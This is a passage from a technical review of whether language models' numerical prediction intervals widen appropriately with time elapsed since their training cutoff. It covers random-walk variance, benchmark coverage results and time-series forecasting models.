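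Given these results, stating the date might correct a model's answer to "What year is it?" but leave its intervals as narrow as before. Neither study asked for an interval, so this is untested. Interval widths might follow the year the model gives when asked, the year its verb tense implies, or neither. The tense test also measures only the next word. A model that reasons before answering could subtract its cutoff from the date it was given and use the difference to set the width of its interval, whatever tense it would have used.

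### When the elapsed time is unknown

Without a date, a model should average over the possible elapsed times, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity follows a random walk with a trend of μ a year. If the elapsed time were known to be h, the logarithm would have mean y₀ + μh and variance s₀² + σ²h, where y₀ is the logarithm of the remembered value. Averaging over all possible h gives an overall mean of y₀ + μE[h], where E[h] is the average elapsed time.

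The variance around this centre has two parts. For each h, the quantity varies around its own mean, and the average of that variance is s₀² + σ²E[h]. That mean also lies μ(h − E[h]) away from the overall centre, and the average square of this distance is μ²Var(h). The total is

s₀² + σ²E[h] + μ²Var(h)

For a quantity with no trend, the last term is zero, so only the average elapsed time matters. Suppose a model thinks the elapsed time is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 14 months. The average is 8 months, so the 90% interval for the $100 price is $76 to $131, the same as if exactly 8 months had passed. The mixture isn't quite normal, but the interval still contains the price 90% of the time on average. A trend of 9% a year would widen the interval by about 1%.

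For steadily growing quantities, the last term can be the largest. Suppose a town's population grows by 2% a year with a volatility of 0.2%, and recall is exact. If 8 months are known to have passed, the 90% interval is about 0.3% either side of the centre. If the elapsed time could be anything from 2 to 14 months, the interval is about 1% either side, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the date.

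The variance of quantities with persistent growth, such as the consumer price level, may grow with h² instead of h. The average variance is then proportional to E[h]² + Var(h), so uncertainty about the date widens the interval even without a trend.

### Estimating the date of use

A model can estimate how much time has passed since its training cutoff from how long developers usually take to release models and how long people go on using them. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* lists 20 models that were current on 16 September 2026, ten of them with a published cutoff. For those ten, the median time from cutoff to release was just under five months, and the range was from about two months for Claude Opus 5 to nearly thirteen for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

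On the date of the list, the ten models' knowledge was between 2.5 and 24.5 months old, with an average of 9.7 months and a standard deviation of 6.9. A model that knew nothing about its own version could use those figures as a starting point. They give an interval of $74 to $134 for the $100 price. But these figures give every model equal weight, even though people use some models more than others. If most questions go to the newest models, the average elapsed time per question is shorter. On the other hand, people who download an open model can keep using it long after it drops off such lists.

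A model that knows its version can do better. If people use Claude Fable 5.1 evenly over its first year, the elapsed time ranges from 2 to 14 months, as in the example above. The table compares three ways of setting the interval for the $100 price during that year, assuming exact recall.

| Elapsed time used | Average coverage | Average log interval score, compared with knowing the date |
|---|---|---|
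| The true elapsed time for each question | 90% | – |
| 8 months, the average | 90% | 7% worse |
| 2 months, the figure at release | 62% | 55% worse |

Using the average elapsed time does surprisingly little harm, although coverage falls from nearly 100% at release to 79% a year later. Most of the harm comes from assuming the model is always new.

Putting today's date in the prompt establishes when the period ends, but the date of the remembered value may still be unknown. Suppose a user asks for a price eight months after the stated cutoff, and the model remembers it as $100. If that value is equally likely to date from the cutoff or from a year before it, the average elapsed time is 14 months instead of 8, and the correct interval widens from $76–$131 to $70–$143.

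## How wide language models' numerical intervals are

A language model could widen its intervals at the right rate over time and still miss most true values if the intervals started too narrow. Most research on models' intervals concerns this starting width. In studies from October 2025 to November 2026, models gave intervals with stated probabilities between 80% and 99%, and the share that contained the true value ranged from 9% to 83%. Much of that variation comes from differences between models and between questions, but the way researchers obtain an interval also affects how often it contains the true value.

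### Ways to obtain an interval

The simplest way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for a lower and an upper limit. Another is to ask for a single estimate many times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers. The two intervals can differ greatly, because the spread of repeated answers measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives a share price as $100 every time, the second interval will have no width, however long ago training ended. The same model might still give a sensible range if asked for one.

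Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast the results of economics experiments and sent each request twice. GPT-6 Astra's two estimates differed on average by 0.011 standard deviations of the measured outcome, while its average error was 0.098, so a range built from repeated estimates would probably have missed most of the results. Similarly, in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking for one travel destination at a time produced almost no variety, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 34 or 35 destinations.

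Researchers can also read the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Using these probabilities works well if the whole answer fits in one token, but if the answer is 4,760,000, the first token may reveal little about its size. Training a model to act as an assistant also seems to make the probabilities less useful. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models reproduce the distribution of human responses, compared token probabilities with distributions that the models stated in words. The stated distributions were better for every assistant model tested, but token probabilities worked reasonably well for base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

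The last method reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave the small open model Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and sampled its prediction of the next one 100 times. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the percentiles of those samples from the activity in the model's last eight layers. The probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the samples, so the spread of the model's answers was largely set before it produced a digit. The probe also predicted the next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples did.

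The 91% is the share of the model's own answers that fell inside the intervals, and those answers may be far from the truth. Even a perfect probe would give overconfident intervals if the model were overconfident. Probes also work less well on kinds of data they weren't trained on. Intervals from a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7% of the model's samples on real series, and intervals from one trained on real series contained 82.1% on datasets it hadn't seen. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6.

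### Questions with fixed answers

Some tests use questions whose answers don't change, so if a model's intervals are too narrow, the cause is poor recall or poor estimation, not elapsed time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built one such test, FermiEval, from Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, so 13 means about ten trillion pennies. The test has 500 questions for adjusting a method and 500 for testing it.

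The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all now well out of date. Their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for higher confidence hardly improved coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model perceives only part of the distribution its knowledge implies, as if through a tunnel. On each request it sees a random slice containing a share β of the probability, and treats the slice as the whole. An interval meant to have probability p then really has probability

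β × p

With β at 0.65, coverage would be 59% for a 90% target and 64% for a 99% target, and it could not exceed 65% at any requested confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close to this. But a model that gives ranges of its usual width, whatever confidence the user asks for, would produce the same flat coverage. Under the tunnel account, the slice moves, so the limits should also move noticeably from one request to the next, which could distinguish the two explanations.

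Using token probabilities gave GPT-4o-mini much better coverage, 85% at the 90% target and 90% at the 99% target. But its interval score at the 90% target worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, so the intervals often widened where they didn't need to.

Conformal adjustment worked better. On questions with known answers, this method measures how far each answer falls outside the model's interval, counting distances as negative for answers inside it. It then moves both limits of every new interval outward by a high percentile of those distances. With 500 known answers and a 99% target, that is the fifth-largest distance. The adjusted intervals had almost exactly the intended coverage, and the average interval score improved by about a quarter at the 90% target and by more than half at 99%. The score penalizes width, so the original intervals were too narrow even after accounting for that penalty.

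Larger models' intervals are also too narrow on harder questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Americans in 2017–2018 who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources. The models' 95% intervals contained the answer between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

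These questions are deliberately obscure, and a model would probably do better on a well-known share price or a national population. Still, a model that knows little about a quantity should give a wide interval. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked six leading models for full probability distributions over quantities drawn from real data, and found the distributions about as informative as five samples from that data.

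### Forecasts of real quantities

QuantSightBench, the test by Qin and Andriushchenko described earlier, comes closest to the problem of drifting quantities. Its 1,000 questions cover subjects such as the year's silver supply deficit or the confirmed death toll of an air crash. In April 2026 they reported results for eleven models that could search the test's news articles, and none reached the 90% target. Gemini 3.1 Pro was highest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

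Models generally had better coverage and scores with access to the articles than from memory, and weaker models improved most. When models could search, coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched five times, probably because models search more when a question is hard. But in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140%. The questions were about statistics that aren't in published sources, so the searches may mostly have turned up similar-looking figures for other groups or years.

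Extra reasoning has mixed effects too. On QuantSightBench, when models were given background information but couldn't search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened intervals without significantly changing coverage. Reasoning can help a model combine facts in its prompt, but it can't supply a statistic the model never learned.

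When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without naming a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its log score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop. A request for "a range" is therefore likely to produce a narrower interval than a request for a 90% interval. The models they tested at 80%, 90% and 95% widened their intervals as the target rose, unlike the small models on FermiEval, but not by enough, so coverage fell furthest short of the target at 95%.

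Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' intervals covered less than half of the latter. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to a weak sense of scale. It may also reflect the subject matter, since questions with very large answers are of different kinds from questions with answers below 10. Asking for the same quantity in units and in millions would show which explanation is right.

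All eleven models gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off. This suggests that interval width partly tracks how hard a question is, although the test exaggerates the link because Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true value. If a model answers 80 to 120 and the truth is 50, the relative width is 0.8 and the relative error is 1.0. If the truth is 200, the same interval has a relative width of 0.2 and a relative error of 0.5. Some of the apparent link between width and error can therefore come from the division alone.

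### Share returns with the data supplied

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a forecasting task that did not require it to recall facts. They showed it ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed company's shares and asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% interval. They chose the starting months at random from 1926 to 2023 and obtained 485 usable forecasts.

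GPT-4o's intervals contained the actual return 69.3% of the time, while the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns in the prompt would have contained it 78.0% of the time. The model's intervals averaged 21.1 percentage points in width, against 24.8 for the percentile range, so it gave too little weight to the variation in those returns.

The intervals were too narrow mainly at the top. The return was above the upper limit 19.3% of the time and below the lower limit 11.4% of the time, when each should have been 10%. Monthly returns on individual shares are skewed, because a price can more than double but can't fall by more than 100%, and GPT-4o's upper limits were too low to allow for this. They were too low even though its central forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month when the past returns averaged 1.38%, which alone should have made returns above the interval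 rarer.

Chen and colleagues tried telling the model to think step by step, apply a suitable statistical model, avoid human biases, and imagine a full histogram before answering, but the upper limits stayed too low each time. When they raised the requested confidence from 60% to 98%, the intervals widened roughly as they should, but the widest ones fell furthest short of the historical spread. Even so, GPT-4o's coverage was nearly twice that of the finance executives described earlier, which was 36%. The comparison favors the model, because the executives had to forecast a year ahead, mostly without a table of past returns.

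### Results from late 2026

The best results so far come from Vivalt, in a paper dated 20 November 2026. Models without search received the plan of an economics experiment and forecast its effects. The results could not yet have been in their training text. GPT-5.1's 80% intervals contained 65.3% of the reported effects. Those of five newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) contained between 74.7% and 82.9%, statistically indistinguishable from 80%. Wider intervals also went with larger errors. Vivalt measured both in standard deviations of the outcome, a unit that doesn't depend on how the forecast turned out, so this is better evidence than QuantSightBench's that models give wider intervals on harder questions.

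The test has limited power to detect a moderate shortfall. Its 1,459 questions come from just 36 papers, and only 21 of those were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra on. If errors within a paper were perfectly correlated, the standard error of Astra's coverage would be about nine percentage points.

Good intervals are also easier to give for experiments than for quantities that change over time. Where standard errors were available, about two fifths of Astra's mean squared error was sampling noise in the experiments, which a model can estimate from the planned number of participants. It has no equivalent way to estimate how far a rent has moved since its cutoff. Good intervals on one kind of question don't guarantee good intervals on another. GPT-5.5 was among the models that did well in Vivalt's test, but in *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimate causal effects from data files, poor interval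 coverage lowered its ranking on the noisiest data.

### From coverage to width

Coverage of 65% at a 99% target and coverage of 65% at an 80% target are very different failures. To compare them, suppose that errors are normally distributed, that the intervals are centred correctly on average, and that they are all too narrow by the same factor. Write z(c) for the number of standard deviations either side of the centre that contains a share c of a normal distribution. If the target is p and the coverage is c, the model's width as a share of the width it needs is

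z(c)/z(p)

For FermiEval, z(0.65) is 0.935 and z(0.99) is 2.576, so the intervals were about 36% as wide as they needed to be. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on QuantSightBench, the ratio is 1.256/1.645, so the intervals were about 76% as wide as they needed to be.

| Study | Models | Target | Coverage | Implied share of needed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | Average of three small models | 99% | 65% | 36% |
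| Chen and colleagues, December 2025 | GPT-4o | 80% | 69.3% | 80% |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | Lowest and highest of eleven | 95% | 9% to 44% | 6% to 30% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Lowest and highest of eleven | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 53% to 76% |
| Vivalt, November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 73% |
| Vivalt, November 2026 | Five newer models | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% | 89% to 107% |

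Chen and colleagues measured the widths of the intervals for share returns directly, so we can check the formula against their results. GPT-4o's intervals had 69.3% coverage, and those based on historical percentiles had 78.0%. From these figures, the formula implies that GPT-4o's intervals were 83% as wide as the historical ones, and the measured figure was 85%. The formula can therefore work well, at least when the errors are ordinary.

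A model's shortfall can vary with the target coverage, however. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FermiEval implies that its intervals were 55% of the needed width at a 90% target and 36% at a 99% target. The intervals were about the same width at both targets, but a 99% interval needs to be wider.

Misplaced centres are a more serious problem. Suppose a model gives perfectly calibrated 90% intervals on 88% of questions and makes a gross mistake on the rest, such as answering in the wrong unit. Its coverage will be 79%, and the formula will give its intervals as 76% of the width they need, even though 88% of them are already the right width. Widening every interval by the amount the formula implies would raise coverage only to about 85% and would make the correct intervals too wide.

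QuantSightBench's scores suggest that something like this is happening. If GPT-5.4's errors were normally distributed, its coverage of 75.3% and log score of 7.32 would together imply that its upper limits were typically about 35 times its lower limits. Ranges that wide are hard to believe for silver deficits and death tolls. A much more likely explanation is that most intervals were of ordinary width and a minority missed by very large factors. The implied 53% to 76% in the table is therefore a rough summary of how badly the intervals performed, and multiplying every interval by the inverse would be a mistake.

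The centres of intervals can also be consistently too high or too low. On one set of American health statistics, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. An interval around 18% would have to extend more than 22 points upward to include the true value, so moving the centre would be far better than widening the interval. Ignoring a trend in a drifting quantity also biases the centre, and the error grows every month.

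### What a single coverage figure can't show about time

General overconfidence and an underestimate of the elapsed time can make an interval too narrow by exactly the same amount. Under the √h rule with exact recall, an interval with 76% of the needed width is correct for 0.76², or 58%, of the elapsed time. A model that gives such an interval after fourteen months might be overconfident about everything, or it might be well calibrated but underestimate the elapsed time as eight months.

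Separating these explanations requires measuring coverage or width at several elapsed times. In their published analysis, Qin and Andriushchenko break their results down by magnitude, number of searches, reasoning effort and requested confidence, but not by elapsed time. Comparing models with different cutoffs is a poor substitute. GPT-5.1 had the oldest cutoff in Vivalt's test, September 2024, and the lowest coverage, but the effect of an experiment doesn't change as a model ages, and GPT-5.1 was also the least accurate of the six models.

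## Whether models widen their intervals as time passes

A language model's weights stay the same from one month to the next. If a user asks for a share price and nothing in the prompt hints at the date, the model is as likely to give any particular interval on its first day of use as a year later. Its growth curve against real elapsed time is therefore exactly flat. The interval can widen only if something in the prompt changes, such as today's date or a year named in the question. Experiments are needed only to measure how much the width responds to that date.

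No published study appears to have measured whether language models' numerical intervals widen with time and compared the result with a random walk. Qin and Andriushchenko had questions with outcomes spread over five months, so someone could sort their intervals by date. But the questions that resolved in January were different from those that resolved in September, so a difference in width could come from the subjects rather than the passage of time. Chen and colleagues compared widths with past volatility, but only for forecasts one month ahead, so their results can't show how width changes as forecasts reach further ahead.

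Refusals would complicate any such measurement. Pęzik and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B declined to answer 13% of questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. If a model declines the questions it is least sure about, the intervals it gives will understate how fast its uncertainty grows.

The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from older models that fill in missing words, language models that continue lists of numbers, and models built only for forecasting.

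### Dated news and facts that change

The nearest thing to a growth curve for a language model comes from *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained several versions of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, on news articles from 2010 to 2018 with names and dates blanked out, then asked the models about later years.

One version, "Uniform", was trained on articles from all nine years mixed together, without dates. Another, "Temporal", was trained on the same articles with the year in front of each passage, such as "year: 2014". The prefix helps because facts from different years conflict. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019, and a model trained on both statements without dates tends to divide its probability between the two clubs. With the prefix, it can associate each club with the right years.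 A user can also enter a year later than any in the training data. The baseline was a T5 model given extra training on Wikipedia instead of news, then briefly fine-tuned on facts that change over time.

In the first test, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year to later ones, from 2019 to 2029. All the models they compared became less confident in the 2018 answer as the year advanced. The Temporal model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for those that had not, which is the right response if facts that changed in the past are more likely to change again.

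The second test used 86 questions about places, grouped by whether the answer changes often, rarely or never. The location of the NBA All-Star Game, for example, changes often, while that of the Space Needle never does. Every answer was one of the 200 largest American cities or one of 249 countries, so the researchers could calculate the entropy of each model's probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one city has all the probability, and ln 200, or about 5.3, if all 200 cities are equally likely. Doubling the width of a normal distribution adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its entropy. A random walk's distribution doubles in width when the elapsed time quadruples, so its entropy should rise by about 0.69.

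The baseline's entropy stayed low and constant for all three groups of facts, however far in the future the question was set. For the Uniform and Temporal models, entropy rose with the year and was highest for facts that change often and lowest for those that never change. The Temporal model's entropy for facts that change rarely or never stayed nearly constant until 2022, then began to rise.

That last rise is a reason for caution, because the Space Needle is no more likely to move in 2027 than in 2021. News from 2018 presumably mentions 2020 fairly often and 2027 hardly at all, so some of the growing uncertainty may just come from the year being unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity alone wouldn't put the three groups in the right order.

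Dhingra and colleagues also expected entropy to rise fastest for the facts that change most often, but this holds only at first. If an event moves to a new city every year, uncertainty about its location should reach its maximum in the first year for which no host has been announced, and stay there. An athlete's home city, which changes every few years, should keep becoming less certain for longer. The order of the groups by entropy is therefore a better test than how fast each group's entropy rises.

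The researchers chose the 86 questions themselves and warn that the set is probably biased. They also note that entropy depends on both how unsure the model is and how many answers are plausible. Greater uncertainty didn't come with better predictions of change. On facts from 2019 and 2020, the Temporal model scored 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers and the Uniform model scored 19.8. Neither could predict the facts that had changed, and the Temporal model scored higher because it was better at carrying forward those that hadn't.

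### One step of a random walk

With a simulated random walk, the experimenter knows the true distribution exactly. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) used Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of the random walk. The simulation produces each value from the last by

X_{t+Δt} = X_t + μΔt + σ√Δt × Z

where Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The correct prediction for the next value is therefore a normal distribution centred on the last value plus a small trend, with standard deviation σ√Δt. The study wrote the simulated values out as text, and read the language model's probabilities for the next number. They agreed well with the true distribution. To see how quickly the model learned, the study repeated this for ten simulated paths and tracked the distance between the two distributions as the list grew longer.

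A language model can pick up volatility from a list of numbers. *Density estimation with LLMs* (Liu, Boullé and Sarfati, 2024) examined how Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral estimate a distribution from examples in the prompt. Their estimates resembled those of a standard statistical method that places a small bump of probability on each observed value and adds the bumps together, except that the models adjusted the width and shape of the bumps as they went. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compared six models' predictions with the true probabilities for 40 versions of a simulated process driven by a hidden state. This test, too, covered only predictions of the next item.

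An accurate one-step forecast is nearly enough to produce the whole growth curve. The model can draw a next value, add it to the list, and repeat for twelve steps. If it does this a few hundred times from the same starting list, the spread of the values at step h is the width for that horizon. Because the variances of independent steps add, the spread should grow with √h without the model having to calculate that growth. A one-step spread that is 20% too small would make the whole curve 20% too low.

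This works only if the model's draws follow its distribution. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models have difficulty drawing numbers even from a distribution the user specifies. When a model writes many draws in one answer, the earlier draws can at first help it correct imbalances, but past a certain length they pull later draws further from the target distribution.

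Models can also put the centre of the interval in the wrong place. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, language models extrapolated recent trends too far, most of all for series with little persistence, and this error was hard to eliminate. Suppose a model projects a false trend of 10% a year onto the $100 price, which has a volatility of 0.20 and no trend, and gives a 90% interval of exactly the right width. The interval will contain the price 86% of the time after one year and 74% after four, because the error in the centre grows in proportion to time, while the width grows only with the square root of time.

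### Feeding a model its own output

In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) had language models continue a series for many steps. Their main example was the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how the components of a metal alloy separate. They solved it numerically, recorded the solution at 14 points in space, and wrote the values as three-digit numbers. They then gave three Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) 16 time steps in this form, with no instructions or mention of the equation, and the models generated the next ten.

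The errors grew roughly as a power of the number of steps. Averaged over 50 random starting conditions, the entropy of all three models' predictions fell, so the models became more confident as they became less accurate. The smallest model had the highest entropy throughout.

Each number a model writes becomes part of its prompt, and nothing marks it as a guess. By the tenth step, the model is working from 16 time steps of data and nine of its own predictions, and it treats all 25 alike. In separate tests that used only real data, the same models grew more confident as the list lengthened beyond about ten time steps. Adding guesses to the list probably has the same effect. The models' default settings for choosing each number also favour likelier values, so the continuation may look more regular than the models' own probabilities imply. Bao and colleagues describe the result as a self-reinforcing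 belief.

This is not yet evidence of a shrinking interval. The entropy in the study describes uncertainty about one step, given everything written so far. For a random walk, the correct one-step uncertainty is the same at every step, while the spread across many separate continuations grows with √h. Suppose that a model's one-step standard deviation starts at the right value and shrinks by 10% with each step. After h steps, the spread across continuations is

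σ × √((1 − 0.81^h)/0.19)

After ten steps this is 2.15σ, when it should be 3.16σ, and it can never exceed 2.29σ. The interval would still widen but soon level off, as if the quantity were returning to a usual level.

The equation is also deterministic, so each step has one correct answer and an ideal model would have zero entropy throughout. Falling entropy is a mistake here only because the models became less accurate as they became more confident. The models were small, too. The researchers saw similar error growth in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, but even that is much smaller than a leading assistant.

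An assistant that answers "about $100, probably between $70 and $143" takes a single step from the remembered value to today, so none of this applies directly. It could apply if the assistant first writes down a price for each month of the period, because by the last month its own invented prices would look like a record of what happened.

### Models built for forecasting

Time-series models show what a similar kind of network can do when it is used only for forecasting. Amazon's Chronos began as a T5-type language model. Cerutti (2025) explains in *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators* that Chronos rescales a series, sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins, and treats the bins as words. It then generates many possible futures, and their spread gives the interval.

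For each year from 1980 to 2021, Cerutti had Chronos forecast quarterly American unemployment from the previous ten years of quarterly figures. The 90% intervals widened from the first quarter to the fourth. The last column below uses the previous section's formula to convert coverage into width.

| Quarters ahead | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Implied share of needed width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 42 (93%) | 110% |
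| 2 | 35 of 42 (83%) | 84% |
| 3 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 68% |
| 4 | 32 of 42 (76%) | 72% |

The intervals widened, but the errors grew faster. If misses were independent, correct 90% intervals would miss 11 or more of 42 outcomes only about 0.2% of the time. The misses weren't entirely independent, since the largest errors came in a few recessions, some of which lasted into a second year. Still, a rise in unemployment tends to continue for several quarters, and the American forecasters' errors described earlier also grew faster than √h. A model that widened its intervals in proportion to √h, as for a random walk, would also have widened them too slowly.

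Cho and Matteson tested a newer version of Chronos on four other series, up to 16 steps ahead, with 80% intervals. The table compares forecasts 9 to 16 steps ahead with those 1 to 4 steps ahead. For a random walk, the typical interval should be about 2.3 times as wide in the later group. "Widening needed" is the growth in width that would have kept both groups at 80% coverage, assuming normally distributed errors.

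| Series | Coverage, 1–4 steps | Coverage, 9–16 steps | Actual widening | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River flow | 82% | 70% | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| New York electricity demand | 76% | 77% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Bike hires in Washington | 80% | 82% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 80% | 83% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

Chronos had no information about what the series measured, yet it widened its intervals most for the river and least for the air pollution, the series that needed the most and least widening. For three of the four series, it widened them by nearly the right amount. For the river, the other two models in the study, Moirai and TimesFM, widened their intervals by factors of 2.3 and 2.4, but their coverage implies that they needed a factor of about 2.6.

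In larger comparisons, coverage fell at longer horizons, but by very different amounts. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a later version, on nine simulated processes. Coverage of its 80% intervals was 78.8% over the first 12 steps and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48. Coverage for a conventional statistical method that chooses its own formula fell slightly more, from 76.0% to 72.0%. The small model in *TinyCast* (2026) had a much larger drop, from 83.0% at short horizons to 67.4% at medium and 60.0% at long. To check whether the long-horizon datasets were simply harder, its developers kept only the 14 datasets that appear at all three horizons, and the gap between short and long grew from 23 points to 26.

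Calibration at very long range seems to depend on the model's design. On network traffic data, *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated ten steps ahead but severely overconfident 1,800 steps ahead. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed well calibrated throughout. The study suggests that some designs stop representing uncertainty accurately over long chains of predictions.

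Many of these models forecast a block of steps at once and make longer forecasts by feeding the block back in as if it were data. If a model feeds back only its central forecast, it treats that forecast as a known value, so the next block's interval starts narrow again. For a random walk, an 80% interval that is the right width for 12 steps contains the value only 64% of the time after 24 steps. Feeding back many sampled futures avoids this, because they have already spread apart when the next block begins. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared ways of making long forecasts for this reason, and found that time-series models in general were not consistently overconfident or underconfident.

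All of these models receive the recent history of the series as input. A language model that answers from memory may recall only a few past values, so it has less data for estimating volatility. The results from the models given the history show that a network can learn different growth curves for different series, so the technology itself probably doesn't prevent this.

### Accuracy by time to resolution

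Several forecasting tests report accuracy by horizon, but not interval width. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on events from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on questions such as which team will win a championship. The test, Prophet Arena, covers 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport. The models receive recent news and the latest market prices, and they forecast each event at several times before it is settled.

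Yang and colleagues score the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores generally improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models did better than the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market reacted faster to late news and overtook them near the end.

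Such a curve doesn't show whether the models adjusted their confidence. If the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Suppose a yes-or-no fact is 95% likely to still hold after a short time and 75% likely after a long one. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, worsens from 0.048 to 0.188. The expected score of a forecaster who says 95% both times worsens from 0.048 to 0.228, and most of that deterioration is unavoidable because the honest forecaster's score worsens too. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that raw scores at different horizons mix skill with difficulty, and they use the market's score to allow for this.

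The better test would compare stated probabilities with actual frequencies separately for each horizon, but Yang and colleagues' main calibration figures pool the horizons. In those figures, GPT-5's stated probabilities differed from the frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the market's. A model could get a good pooled figure by being overconfident about distant events and underconfident about near ones. Even a good result at every horizon would be hard to interpret, because the market prices in the prompt already move toward 0% or 100% as an event approaches, and a model could copy them.

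### Four ways a growth curve can go wrong

A model's intervals can fail to follow the benchmark in at least four ways.

- A flat curve keeps the same width however much time has passed.
- A curve of the right shape at too low a level widens by the right proportion from a starting width that is too narrow.
- Uniform widening stretches every interval by the same factor, whether the quantity is a share price or a rent.
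- A shrinking curve gives narrower intervals for later dates.

The table shows how each would affect the coverage of 90% intervals for the $100 price, with a volatility of 0.20, and a rent with a volatility of 0.04. Recall error is 0.05 for both. In every row except "Right shape", the intervals are correct after three months. The uniform curve then widens by a factor of 1.8 by the end of two years, and the shrinking curve narrows to 0.7 times its first width.

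| Growth curve | Price, 3 months | Price, 2 years | Rent, 3 months | Rent, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Flat | 90% | 48% | 90% | 76% |
| Right shape, 76% of the needed width | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Uniform widening | 90% | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| Shrinking | 90% | 35% | 90% | 59% |

Uniform widening is the easiest error to miss. After two years, the price intervals are much too narrow and the rent intervals much too wide, but coverage averaged over the two is 86%, which looks like a minor shortfall.

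The curve is certain to be flat when the prompt gives no clue to the date. When the question names a year, the only clear example of a flat curve is the 2021 baseline, a model far smaller than any current assistant. A modern model might still produce a nearly flat curve if it bases its intervals on a mistaken belief about today's date, but there is no direct evidence either way.

The evidence that models' intervals are too narrow overall is much stronger. Epstein and colleagues and most of the other studies in the previous section found this, but on questions where elapsed time played little or no part, so they can't show that intervals widen at the right rate. The time-series results suggest that a model's intervals can also start at about the right width and then widen too slowly, a milder version of the flat curve.

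Several results count against uniform widening. The news-trained T5 models put frequently and rarely changing facts in the right order, and Chronos widened its intervals by different amounts for different series. Qin and Andriushchenko also found wider intervals on questions where models made larger errors, although their measurement method exaggerates the link. But a model can put quantities in the right order and still get the amounts badly wrong. For example, if a model widened its two-year intervals by a factor of 2 for the price and 1.7 for the rent, the order would be right, but the correct factors would be 2.6 and 1.4.

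The evidence is weakest for uncertainty that shrinks over time. It comes from the physical simulations, where uncertainty fell from step to step but nobody measured the spread across continuations.

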